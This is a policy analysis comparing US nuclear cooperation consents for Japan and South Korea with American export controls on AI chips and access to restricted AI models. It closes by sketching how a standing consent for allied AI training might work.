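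South Korea also gave up reprocessing in a 1992 joint declaration, in which it and North Korea promised not to possess "nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities". North Korea repeatedly broke the promise and used such facilities to make weapons. During the talks that led to the 2015 agreement, American officials still wanted South Korea to keep its promise, in case the North returned to negotiations on disarmament. That argument is weaker now that North Korea demands recognition as a nuclear-armed state, although a South Korean plant would end whatever is left of the declaration.

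In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling the IAEA. They had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. The IAEA's board expressed concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. The amounts were far too small for a weapon, but opponents of Korean reprocessing could now point to laboratory work that inspectors had missed for years.

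It is unclear how much these experiments affected American policy. *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman on the President's Submission* (2015) praised South Korea's "strong track record" on non-proliferation and did not mention the experiments. Kim and Hibbs say that Washington did not expect Seoul to build weapons, partly because the United States guaranteed South Korea's security, but that American officials worried other countries would ask for the same permission. When asked about Japan, the officials replied that it had reprocessed since 1977, had always been in good standing and did not have North Korea on its border.

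Researchers at South Korea's state nuclear institute give a similar explanation in *A PEST Analysis Based on the U.S.–Japan Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which examines the reasons the Reagan administration gave Congress for trusting Japan. They conclude that technology alone did not decide the matter. Japan had experience of the whole fuel cycle, a stable security position and a public firmly opposed to nuclear weapons, whereas South Korean opinion on weapons shifts with the threat from North Korea. The institute develops pyroprocessing and would gain from American consent, so it had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

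The pattern among other US partners, including India, suggests that Japan's existing reprocessing plant was the most important difference, though a comparison of Japan and South Korea alone cannot show this. South Korea's weapons effort matters mainly because it led Washington to prevent the purchase of a reprocessing plant, which might have put Seoul in the same position as Japan.

### What the 2015 agreement offers instead

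South Korea and the United States began negotiating a new agreement in October 2010. South Korea wanted advance consent for enrichment and reprocessing, and the Obama administration would not give it. The two governments had to extend the old agreement by two years, to March 2016, to avoid a gap in nuclear trade. In a 2013 speech in Seoul, Robert Einhorn, Obama's former chief negotiator, described the American answer as "not now" rather than "no, never".

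The new agreement deferred the question of consent and set up a procedure for considering it later. It created a High-Level Bilateral Commission, led by the US Deputy Secretary of Energy and a South Korean vice minister of foreign affairs, with working groups on spent fuel, fuel supply, nuclear security, and exports and export controls.

To get consent for pyroprocessing, South Korea has to go through several steps:

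1. A joint study examines whether the technology works, whether it makes economic sense and whether it is acceptable on non-proliferation grounds.
2. The two governments discuss the results in the commission and try to identify suitable ways of managing spent fuel.
3. They must agree that the technology does not significantly increase the risk of proliferation and that they would detect any diversion early.
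4. They must also agree that it will not build up more "group actinides" (plutonium and the similar elements that come out with it) than South Korea reasonably needs.
5. They record any consent in writing. On the American side, the Secretary of Energy makes the final judgment about proliferation risk.

South Korea may enrich uranium only if the commission finds an option that both governments accept and the governments then agree to it in writing. Even then, South Korea may not enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

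The condition on surplus material was new. A former American official told the Arms Control Association that it appeared in no other agreement and that Washington did not "want to see another Japan happen". Rokkasho, designed to separate far more plutonium than Japan's reactors can now use, would have had difficulty meeting the condition. US officials have seen how Japan used the terms South Korea is requesting.

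The agreement allowed Washington to say truthfully that it had not approved pyroprocessing, and Seoul to say that the option remained open. The congressional analyst thought the negotiators had intended this. A former congressional staff member worried that American officials would eventually give way, because "friends are often harder to say no to", but so far they have not. *Korea presses US for expanded nuclear fuel rights*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the enrichment path had produced no progress in a decade.

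### Pyroprocessing and the joint study

Conventional reprocessing dissolves spent fuel in acid, whereas pyroprocessing uses molten salt and electric current. Electroreduction first turns the oxide fuel into metal, and most of the uranium is then collected on an electrode. Operators then recover the plutonium together with other heavy elements, and the mixture can go into fuel for a fast reactor.

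South Korean scientists argue that this mixture would be much less useful for weapons than pure plutonium. American officials once shared some of their interest in pyroprocessing, and the two countries began joint research in the early 2000s. But during George W. Bush's presidency, the Energy Department decided that pyroprocessing was a form of reprocessing, and so required American consent, because a country could modify the equipment to obtain plutonium suitable for weapons. The 2015 agreement allows electroreduction for research, a stage of pyroprocessing that does not separate plutonium from the spent fuel.

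In 2011 South Korea and the United States began a ten-year joint study of pyroprocessing and other ways of managing spent fuel. They finished the final report in 2021 but have not published it in full. South Korea kept funding the research, so its officials evidently thought the results justified more work. The two governments have not published a joint finding that pyroprocessing meets all the conditions in their agreement. The United States did not give advance consent after the study ended, and five years later South Korea still needs its permission for the most important stages.

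South Korea's larger problem, which the study could not have solved, is that it has no commercial fast reactor to burn the recovered material. Japan's lack of such reactors left it with a plutonium surplus.

### "Nuclear sovereignty"

Some South Koreans call for "nuclear sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Washington and treatment as an equal. *Beyond the Politics of the U.S.–South Korea 123 Agreement* (Duyeon Kim, 2014) traces how a technical negotiation became tied to this demand. Under President Lee Myung-bak, who took office in 2008, officials and nuclear scientists linked enrichment and reprocessing to a plan for "energy independence". His successor, Park Geun-hye, promised in her campaign to replace the agreement, and in May 2013 she told a joint session of the US Congress that the two countries needed a "modernized, mutually beneficial successor" to it.

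Governments of both main parties have made this demand. It emerged in the mid-2000s under Roh Moo-hyun, a progressive, and the two conservative presidents who followed him took it further. In 2025 Lee Jae Myung, of the progressive Democratic Party, got the first American promise of support. The parties differ more over nuclear weapons. Unlike Lee, his conservative predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, suggested that South Korea might need its own.

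The demand combines several arguments, and American officials have a different reply to each.

South Korea is running short of storage space for spent fuel, and supporters of pyroprocessing say it would reduce the volume. Park Geun-hye reportedly departed from her script to press the point with Obama. American officials reply that the country can solve the problem without reprocessing, for example by building more storage or sending fuel abroad. This seems right for the next few decades, because a commercial pyroprocessing plant would take years to build and South Korea would have to store the fuel in the meantime.

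**Fuel supply.** South Korea imports about 94 per cent of its energy and has no enrichment plant. *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Connery 2026), a policy paper by a former White House nuclear official, argues that the 2026 war with Iran strengthened the case for energy autonomy by disrupting oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. But reactor fuel does not come through the strait, and a power company can store years' worth of it much more easily than oil. Dependence on enrichment services is a better argument for autonomy, since Russia dominates the market. The United States has promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel, and Korean companies are investing in an enrichment plant in Ohio, which gives them some security without a plant at home. If South Korea had its own plant, it would still have to import the uranium.

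South Korea's nuclear industry wants to enrich uranium so that it can sell fuel along with its reactors, as Russia does. American officials can point out that South Korea won a contract for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and has since won another in the Czech Republic, without being able to enrich. An enrichment plant might help with some buyers, but South Korea can apparently compete without one.

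Many South Koreans resent the Japanese consent because they see it as a sign of how Washington ranks its allies. Kim found that Washington's treatment of India, and its willingness in 2014 to let Iran keep some enrichment, made the resentment worse. Some supporters of a similar consent for South Korea would value an American acknowledgement of the right to enrich and reprocess even if the country never used it. Washington replies that a nuclear agreement does not measure the strength of an alliance, that the NPT gives no country a right to a particular technology, and that Japan and India already had their plants.

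This reply was consistent until 2026, but the Saudi agreement makes it much harder to defend. That agreement could lead to an enrichment plant in a country that has none and accepts looser inspections than South Korea does. Connery expects Seoul to argue that, if Congress lets the Saudi agreement through, Washington can no longer cite Congress as its reason for refusing South Korea.

Officials in Seoul say their plans are purely civilian, but North Korea's arsenal has made a South Korean bomb a respectable subject of debate. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey published in 2022, 71 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons. That figure does not measure support for reprocessing, and people may answer differently when a question mentions sanctions or the loss of American protection. But it helps explain why American officials are cautious about reprocessing,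 which could give South Korea a weapons option.

The United States has responded by promising to defend South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and through the Nuclear Consultative Group, where the allies discuss how that would work. South Koreans have some reason to doubt the promise. The joint statement from the group's June 2026 meeting left out an earlier warning that a North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime, and the Iran war had drawn American forces and missile defences away from Asia.

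The weapons option makes the other arguments less persuasive in Washington. In December 2024 the US Energy Department put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries. *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* (Davenport, 2025) connects the list with proliferation risk and notes Yoon's remarks about weapons. South Korea's foreign ministry said the reason was security at American laboratories. The listing is therefore weak evidence that Washington suspected a weapons plan, but its timing made the suspicion harder to dismiss.

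### What the November 2025 promise said

Trump and Lee met in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 29 October 2025, and the White House published a joint fact sheet about two weeks later. In it, the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. This was a real change from earlier administrations, which had turned down the same request. But the fact sheet requires the process to be consistent with the existing nuclear agreement and "subject to U.S. legal requirements".

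Under those qualifications, South Korea must still satisfy the commission and obtain written consent, as the existing agreement requires, and American law still requires a judgment about timely warning before any reprocessing. The United States promised to support a process but did not specify a date, a plant or a list of approved activities. Read strictly, the fact sheet commits Washington to use the 2015 procedure more willingly than before.

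The South Korean government read the fact sheet more ambitiously. Wi Sung-lac, Lee's national security adviser, said that the two countries had settled the direction but would need further talks to adjust the existing agreement. He added that the extent of the changes "will depend on future discussions", according to The Asia Business Daily. Connery suspects that the fact sheet was delayed by two weeks because the two countries had difficulty agreeing on the details.

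### The talks of 2026

The first formal talks took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026. Park Yoon-joo, South Korea's first vice foreign minister, met Allison Hooker, the State Department's under secretary for political affairs. According to The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*, they agreed to seek substantive results as soon as possible, set up a way to review progress during the year and speed up later consultations. The announcement did not mention any agreement on enrichment or reprocessing.

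By 13 July, the South Korean news agency Newspim had reported that the working-level negotiations were in difficulty and moving much more slowly than expected, although everyone had known they would be hard. In its headline, Newspim called restoring trust the key.

At a background briefing in Seoul on 29 October, an American official said he saw "opportunities for collaboration with each country" on enrichment and reprocessing but that many issues remained, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. The remark did not commit Washington to anything, and "each country" suggests that he was not describing a special offer to South Korea. He was more definite about business. *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park, 2026) reports that he said the nuclear agreement did not prevent Korean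 companies from joining American projects.

The next day, a senior presidential official said that the follow-up security talks were on hold and that the governments had not scheduled a second round, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

Much of the delay had little to do with plutonium. The 2025 deal also included $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States and lower American tariffs. None of these promises legally depends on the others, but *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reported that Lee's National Security Office had acknowledged that delays in the investment projects held up the security talks. The allies were also arguing over intelligence, some of which Washington stopped sharing with Seoul after South Korea's unification minister publicly named a suspected North Korean enrichment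 site.

Relations improved slightly in the following weeks. On 23 November Lee replaced two senior officials who favoured more independence from Washington. On 4 December his ambassador to the United States, Kang Kyung-wha, said she expected the talks to resume but could not say when. She hoped a meeting between Lee and Trump at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December would help, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*.

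Another South Korean official warned that the incoming Democratic Congress would be harder to persuade about enrichment and reprocessing. This matters politically, but the Democrats could not simply veto an amended Korean agreement, because the review rules that favoured Reagan in 1988 would also favour Trump. Permission under the existing agreement would probably face an even shorter review.

### Submarine fuel is a separate question

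In the 2025 fact sheet, the United States also gave approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. The submarines and the civil fuel cycle need different legal arrangements, although many reports discuss them together and the same officials covered both in June.

The 2015 agreement forbids South Korea from using material covered by it for any military purpose, including powering a submarine that carries only conventional weapons. South Korea's foreign ministry therefore said in June that submarine fuel would need its own agreement under American law, while the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were "purely for civilian and commercial purposes". Japanese-style consent would not allow submarine fuel either, because Japan's agreement has the same ban.

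South Korea plans to build the submarines at home, launch the first in the mid-2030s and use uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. In the fact sheet, the United States promised to work on "avenues to source fuel" but did not promise to supply any. In September 2026 South Korea told the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material that a country removes from normal inspection for non-explosive military use.

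The submarines still affect the civil negotiation. A plant that made fuel for power stations could, with changes, make fuel for submarines, so American officials have to consider whether civil consent might later support a military programme. South Korea could reduce this concern by buying the submarine fuel abroad, which its defence minister seemed to have in mind when he said the country could build its first submarine in ten years "as long as fuel is available".

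### What could South Korea realistically get?

The United States could legally give South Korea consent like Japan's by agreeing to a list of plants and approving reprocessing there for decades. But South Korea has no commercial plant to put on the list, and American officials wrote the condition about surplus material to avoid repeating the Japanese experience. They would also have to defend a much larger permission than the one they refused in 2015, while South Koreans openly debate nuclear weapons. Trump might overrule these objections as part of a wider bargain. Otherwise, Seoul is unlikely to get Japanese terms before the present agreement expires.

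A narrower permission is more realistic. Washington could allow later stages of pyroprocessing research with limited amounts of American-origin fuel, or approve in advance the return of MOX fuel from Europe. It could also agree to enrichment below 20 per cent at one plant, with a limit on output. The governments could do most of this through the commission, without rewriting the agreement. South Korea would get a visible concession, and American officials would keep the right to decide on any expansion.

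**An American-run enrichment plant** in South Korea would follow the idea under study for Saudi Arabia. Connery describes it as a "black box" that would give the host country fuel but no access to the technology. This would help with fuel supply and exports, and Seoul could say that it had done at least as well as Riyadh. South Korea might also argue that it was keeping the 1992 declaration, since an American company would possess the plant. But people who want nuclear sovereignty would hardly be satisfied with a plant that kept Korean engineers out. Washington also has a commercial reason to hesitate, because it has put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity at home, and Korean customers are helping to pay for some of the expansion.

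The current arrangement will most likely stay in place in the near future. The governments held one round of talks in 2026, and what they do next depends partly on investment and tariffs. South Korea loses little by waiting, because its reactors can run on imported fuel. It will also have more bargaining power as the agreement approaches its end, with consultations due soon after November 2032. By then, American companies may depend even more on Korean reactor parts and money, and it will be clear whether the United States has helped Saudi Arabia enrich uranium.

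## What lasting permissions do American allies have for AI chips and models?

No American ally has a promise on AI comparable to Japan's nuclear consent. Japanese and South Korean companies can usually buy the most advanced American AI chips for use in their own countries without a licence, but only because current export rules do not require one. The Commerce Department can change those rules without either government's agreement. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly decide who gets access to them.

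The United States and its companies can control chips, model weights and access to models. Advanced chips do the calculations needed to train and run AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. A developer can also keep the weights to itself and let customers use the model over the internet.

| What the foreign partner wants | Who decides | Position in late 2026 | How it can end |
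|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for use in Japan or South Korea | Commerce Department | No licence needed for most uses | New regulation, or a notice to a particular company |
| AI chips for use in the United Arab Emirates | Commerce Department | Standing permission for named recipients | New regulation; two companies' permission expires in April 2027 |
| American tools for South Korean chip plants in China | Commerce Department | Annual licences with quantity limits | Expiry each year |
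| Model weights | Mostly the developer | Published to everyone, or shared by contract | As the contract provides; nobody can recall published weights |
| Restricted models | Mostly the developer | Access for selected users and testers | The developer withdraws access |

### Japan and South Korea under the AI Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which commercial exports need a licence. Before 2025 it required one for advanced AI chips going to China and a range of other countries, but not to most allies. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule required a licence for exports to every country, with looser or stricter terms depending on which of three tiers the country was in.

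The rule left chip imports generally unrestricted for a top tier of 18 allies, including Japan and South Korea, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Washington therefore treated the two countries alike on AI chips, which it had never done on reprocessing. Countries in the bottom tier, which covered Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could get almost nothing.

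All other countries were in the middle tier, which had quantity limits. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives these limits in terms of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. A single buyer could import up to 1,700 without a licence. Buyers without special status could together import 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington. A company that met strict security requirements could get up to 320,000.

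The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to export unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exceptions for some allied countries.

For Japan and South Korea, the top tier was close to a standing permission, with no expiry date and no need for buyers to justify each order. But BIS had created it by regulation, without a treaty or a vote in Congress. The next administration's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the whole scheme (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

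### What replaced it

The Diffusion rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, but BIS told its officials not to enforce it and went back to requiring licences for the narrower group of countries. In early 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement based on the size of each order. The buyer of a cluster of 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, and its government would have had to give the US government security assurances. These demands could have applied to buyers in Asia and Europe as well as the Middle East. The department withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

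The replacement for the Diffusion rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded it. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) describes the new rule's purpose as stopping restricted buyers from using American chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists the country tiers and the control on model weights among the parts that BIS revoked.

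Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to:

- countries that BIS already listed as security or proliferation concerns, apart from some close partners;
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China;
- the United Arab Emirates, unless everyone receiving the chips is on an approved list.

Japan and South Korea are not on any of these lists, so their companies can still buy chips for ordinary use without a licence.

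But an alliance does not guarantee this freedom, since Thailand is a US treaty ally and now needs licences. American-owned companies there can still receive chips without a licence if their suppliers report to BIS every month, but Thai companies cannot. The Secretary of Commerce can extend the licence requirement to more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The rule does not require the affected country's consent or advance notice to it.

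### The conditions on chips in Japan and South Korea

Suppose a Japanese company buys 10,000 H100 chips for a data centre near Tokyo. It needs no American licence and can train any model for Japanese customers. A year later, it wants to rent 1,000 of the chips to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company.

It would now need permission from BIS. The November rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this American measure of a chip's computing power, so the 1,000 chips in the example exceed the limit of roughly 760.

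Equipment already installed abroad, including chips in Japan, can come to need authorisation because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to such companies have 90 days from the rule's start, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

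American control therefore stays with the chips after the sale, much as it stays with nuclear fuel. The nuclear controls are stricter in one way, because Japan needs American consent to reprocess fuel even for its own power stations, whereas the chip rule depends mainly on who the customer is. But Japan agreed to the nuclear controls in a treaty and got promises in return, while BIS wrote the chip controls alone.

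BIS can also narrow the permission for one buyer at a time. A new provision lets it tell a company that a licence is needed to send specified items to certain people or places, if there is a risk that restricted customers will use them. If a foreign data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Japanese operator that kept its customer list secret could therefore have trouble buying more chips.

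The legal basis for parts of the rule is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS can impose every part of the rule without it. A successful challenge would remove one of the main conditions on chips in allied countries, but it would not give those countries a right to be supplied.

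Chip designers in close allies also have an advantage. The rule requires foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Designers in Japan and South Korea can qualify as authorised, but according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers cannot and will face disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

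### The Emirates' list of approved recipients

The United Arab Emirates, which renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its nuclear agreement, has the explicit permission for AI chips that looks most like programmatic consent. In July 2026 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers without licences. At the same time, it announced a wider easing of controls, which it presented as recognition of the country's defence partnership with the United States. The Emirates also reaffirmed its commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American infrastructure, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

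The permission works through a list, as Japan's nuclear consent does. The list covers eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as the Emirati government and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. American suppliers do not need approval for each shipment to a listed recipient if everyone using the chips is also on the list. The usual restrictions on Chinese customers still apply.

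The Emirates has less control over its list than Japan, which can add a plant by giving notice. A company in the Emirates has to apply, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days whether to accept it. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) adds that the permissions for G42 and Core42 will lapse on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies by then.

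The Emirates is also worse off in practice than Japan or South Korea, even though it has an explicit permission and they do not. An unlisted Emirati company needs a licence to import advanced chips, while a similar South Korean company usually does not.

### How South Korean companies lost a standing licence

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix used to have a standing permission, called validated end-user status, to receive American chipmaking equipment at their memory-chip plants in China. Under this status, BIS vets a foreign company once, and American suppliers can then send it specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Commerce Department expanded SK hynix's status in 2023.

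On 2 September 2025 the government published a rule removing both companies' Chinese plants from the programme, effective 31 December. According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), the rule also removed a plant in Dalian still listed under Intel's name, and BIS expected the removals to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

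The government then softened the change by giving both companies annual licences for 2026. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* (2025) reports that Washington had come to see the earlier exemptions as too lenient and wanted to keep advanced technology from China. It mentions no breach by the South Korean companies.

Reports that annual approvals had replaced the standing permission were therefore correct. The new licences are also narrower, because they limit quantities and exclude equipment for expanding capacity or upgrading technology (Nam 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

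By November 2026 this was causing a dispute over SK hynix's plant in Dalian. The company wanted to put American equipment in an empty cleanroom there. Officials regarded this as a possible expansion and held up approval. SK hynix argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for new memory-chip plants in New York, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Under the old status, suppliers could have shipped approved equipment without a new decision on each request.

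This case shows how little legal protection a standing export licence provides. The United States ended the two companies' status, apparently just because its policy had changed, whereas it cannot suspend Japan's nuclear consent for that reason alone. The case is only a partial guide to what might happen to chips in South Korea itself, since the plants are in China and Washington's concern was about China.

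BIS had also developed a version of validated end-user status for data centres. The Diffusion rule divided this status into two types, and qualifying companies could have received large numbers of AI chips without a licence for each order. The November 2026 rule abolished the status.

### What the technology agreements of 2025 promise

The United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" covering AI and other technologies with Japan on 28 October 2025 and with South Korea the next day. The governments said they would work together on AI exports, research and standards, and strengthen ties between the American government's AI testing centre and each partner's AI safety institute.

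These memoranda of cooperation do not create legal obligations. They could make it politically awkward for Washington to cut off chips to either country, but they contain no schedule of approved exports. They also have no equivalent of Article 11 of the nuclear agreement, which binds the parties to make long-term arrangements. Neither memorandum gives the partner country a right to use a restricted American model.

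### Who can use the most restricted models?

Since BIS never enforced its control on model weights and has now revoked it, developers mostly decide where their weights go. If a developer publishes its weights, people in Japan or South Korea can download a copy and keep using it even if the developer later changes its mind. If it keeps them private, it can still contract to run a copy in an allied country. General restrictions on military and weapons uses still apply.

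Developers have even more control when customers use a model over the internet, because they can block certain requests or close an account. For example, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Being in an allied country does not by itself entitle anyone to join that group.

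The British government has had some unusual access to AI models. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, examined Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, The Next Web reported in September.

British officials could thus study a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot use. But access for testing does not let the British government use that version for its own cyber operations or guarantee it access to the next model. The memorandum that Britain and OpenAI signed in July 2025, which provides for closer work with the institute, is voluntary and not legally binding.

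There is no public sign that Japan's or South Korea's AI safety institute had the same access to Astra. In October 2025, Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic, another American developer, to cooperate on evaluating AI, but it does not give the institute a standing right to test unreleased models without their safeguards.

### Does any ally have something close to programmatic consent?

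No American ally has programmatic consent for AI chips or models, in the sense of a lasting promise that the United States can suspend only in exceptional circumstances. Day to day, Japan and South Korea have more freedom with AI chips than Japan has with plutonium. They do not have to put data centres on an agreed list, and there is no general limit on how many chips they can buy. But the United States has not committed to preserving these freedoms.

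The Emirates has the permission closest in form to Japan's reprocessing consent, since it approves named recipients in advance. But that permission is part of an American regulation, and it covers two of those recipients only until April. Samsung and SK hynix had permissions that suppliers could use year after year, but lost them on four months' notice. Britain's access to restricted models depends on the developers' voluntary cooperation.

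The lack of a promise makes little difference to Japanese and South Korean buyers while American policy favours them, but it would matter if that policy changed. BIS has announced, abandoned and replaced a worldwide system of chip controls in less than two years.

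## Could a leading AI power give one ally a similar standing consent?

A leading AI power could give an ally standing permission to train AI models at listed data centres, but copying the Japanese terms would be unwise. Lists of facilities and advance notice would work much as they do for plutonium. Inspection would be harder because the tools are not ready, and a right to demand the return of material would be useless for trained models because anyone can copy them. A permission lasting about five years and open to every ally that meets published conditions looks safer than one given to a single country for decades.

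No agreement limits frontier AI, and no government has proposed this kind of permission, so the example is hypothetical. Arguments without a named author are inferences from the Japanese and South Korean record.

### Nuclear models for governing AI

Many writers have used nuclear history to design rules for AI, but they have paid little attention to agreements between one supplier and one customer. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 of their works, which draw mostly on the IAEA, the NPT, arms control treaties and the failed plans of the 1940s for international control of the atom.

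Some proposals involve a bargain among allies. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and keep chips from countries that refuse to join. It warns that a country could leave the arrangement and still "walk away with shared assets", such as computing power and model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an inspectorate, a chip agreement modelled on the NPT, and a partnership in which the United States develops frontier AI with allied governments and companies.

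Critics think the comparison with nuclear technology is misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has many more ordinary uses than nuclear technology. It has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium, since smugglers have moved advanced chips into China and people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely. AI's strategic value also rises by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

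The first two objections apply most strongly to plans to stop AI from spreading at all. A standing consent for an ally has a smaller aim and only requires the supplier to control enough of the ally's chips for a few years at a time. The article accepts that export controls can delay the spread of AI.

The third objection is more serious, because the ally has to promise not to exceed some limit, and AI has no obvious one. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, which Hatz co-wrote, likewise notes that AI has no clear "weapons-grade" equivalent. But nuclear limits were not obvious either. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence* notes that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line lay, and that governments negotiated where to draw it. Even in the Japanese case, experts still disagree about how useful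 reactor-grade plutonium would be in a weapon. Negotiators could therefore pick a number for AI too, though it would be harder to keep that number meaningful.

### A concrete proposal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a detailed draft agreement limiting frontier AI. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI. The draft measures each training run by the number of calculations it uses. It bans runs above 10^24 and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no approval. The ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations.

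Approval of these medium-sized runs resembles case-by-case approval of reprocessing. For one ally, the leading power could replace it with the following terms:

- The ally may keep three listed data centres, each with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- It may train any model there using up to 10^24 calculations, and only has to notify the supplier beforehand.
- It promises not to exceed that level anywhere, and not to pass the models on without consent.
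- Inspectors have continuous access to the sites.
- The supplier may suspend the permission only in exceptional cases and after consultation.
- The permission lasts 30 years.

These terms require changing the draft so that the leading power decides for its own allies, as the example assumes. Under the current draft, the United States alone could not exempt an ally, because Chinese inspectors must also approve each run. The draft lets its technical body presume approval for activities it considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto that.

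### How the nuclear terms carry over

| Part | Japan's nuclear consent | AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by origin | Covers American fuel and the plutonium made from it | Covers American chips and the models trained on them | For chips, mostly; for models, poorly |
| Listed facilities | Named reprocessing, fuel and storage sites | Data centres with a stated computing limit | Yes |
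| Notification | Notice of new plants and plutonium shipments | Notice of new sites, chip transfers and training runs | Yes, but with less time to react |
| Inspection | IAEA | No inspectorate yet | Not at present |
| Suspension | Only in exceptional cases | The same wording could apply | Partly |
| Return of material | The United States may demand it after a breach | Supplier demands chips and models | Chips only |

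Chips are fairly easy to trace to their suppliers. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. But the United States shares control of this supply chain with its allies. The most advanced chips require Dutch machines, and Japan and South Korea hold key patents or make key inputs. In the nuclear case, Japan has a consent right over Japanese material in the United States, but it hardly matters in practice. An ally that makes essential chip parts, by contrast, would have a credible counter-threat.

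Controlling an AI model by its origin is much harder than controlling plutonium that way. If 60 per cent of the fuel in a reactor is American, the nuclear agreement can cover 60 per cent of the plutonium. A model trained partly on American chips can't be divided like this, so an agreement would have to cover all of it. Even then, the ally could copy the model onto another supplier's chips or use its answers to train a second model, and the governments would have to argue about whether the agreement covered the second one.

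Listing sites should work better because large data centres are hard to hide. The United States launched a voluntary programme of this kind for data centres. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes it as authorising exports to preapproved operators under rigorous compliance measures. Each entry would need to state the site's total computing power, because an operator can greatly increase it in the same building by swapping old chips for faster ones. Rokkasho's planned capacity, by contrast, has stayed the same for decades.

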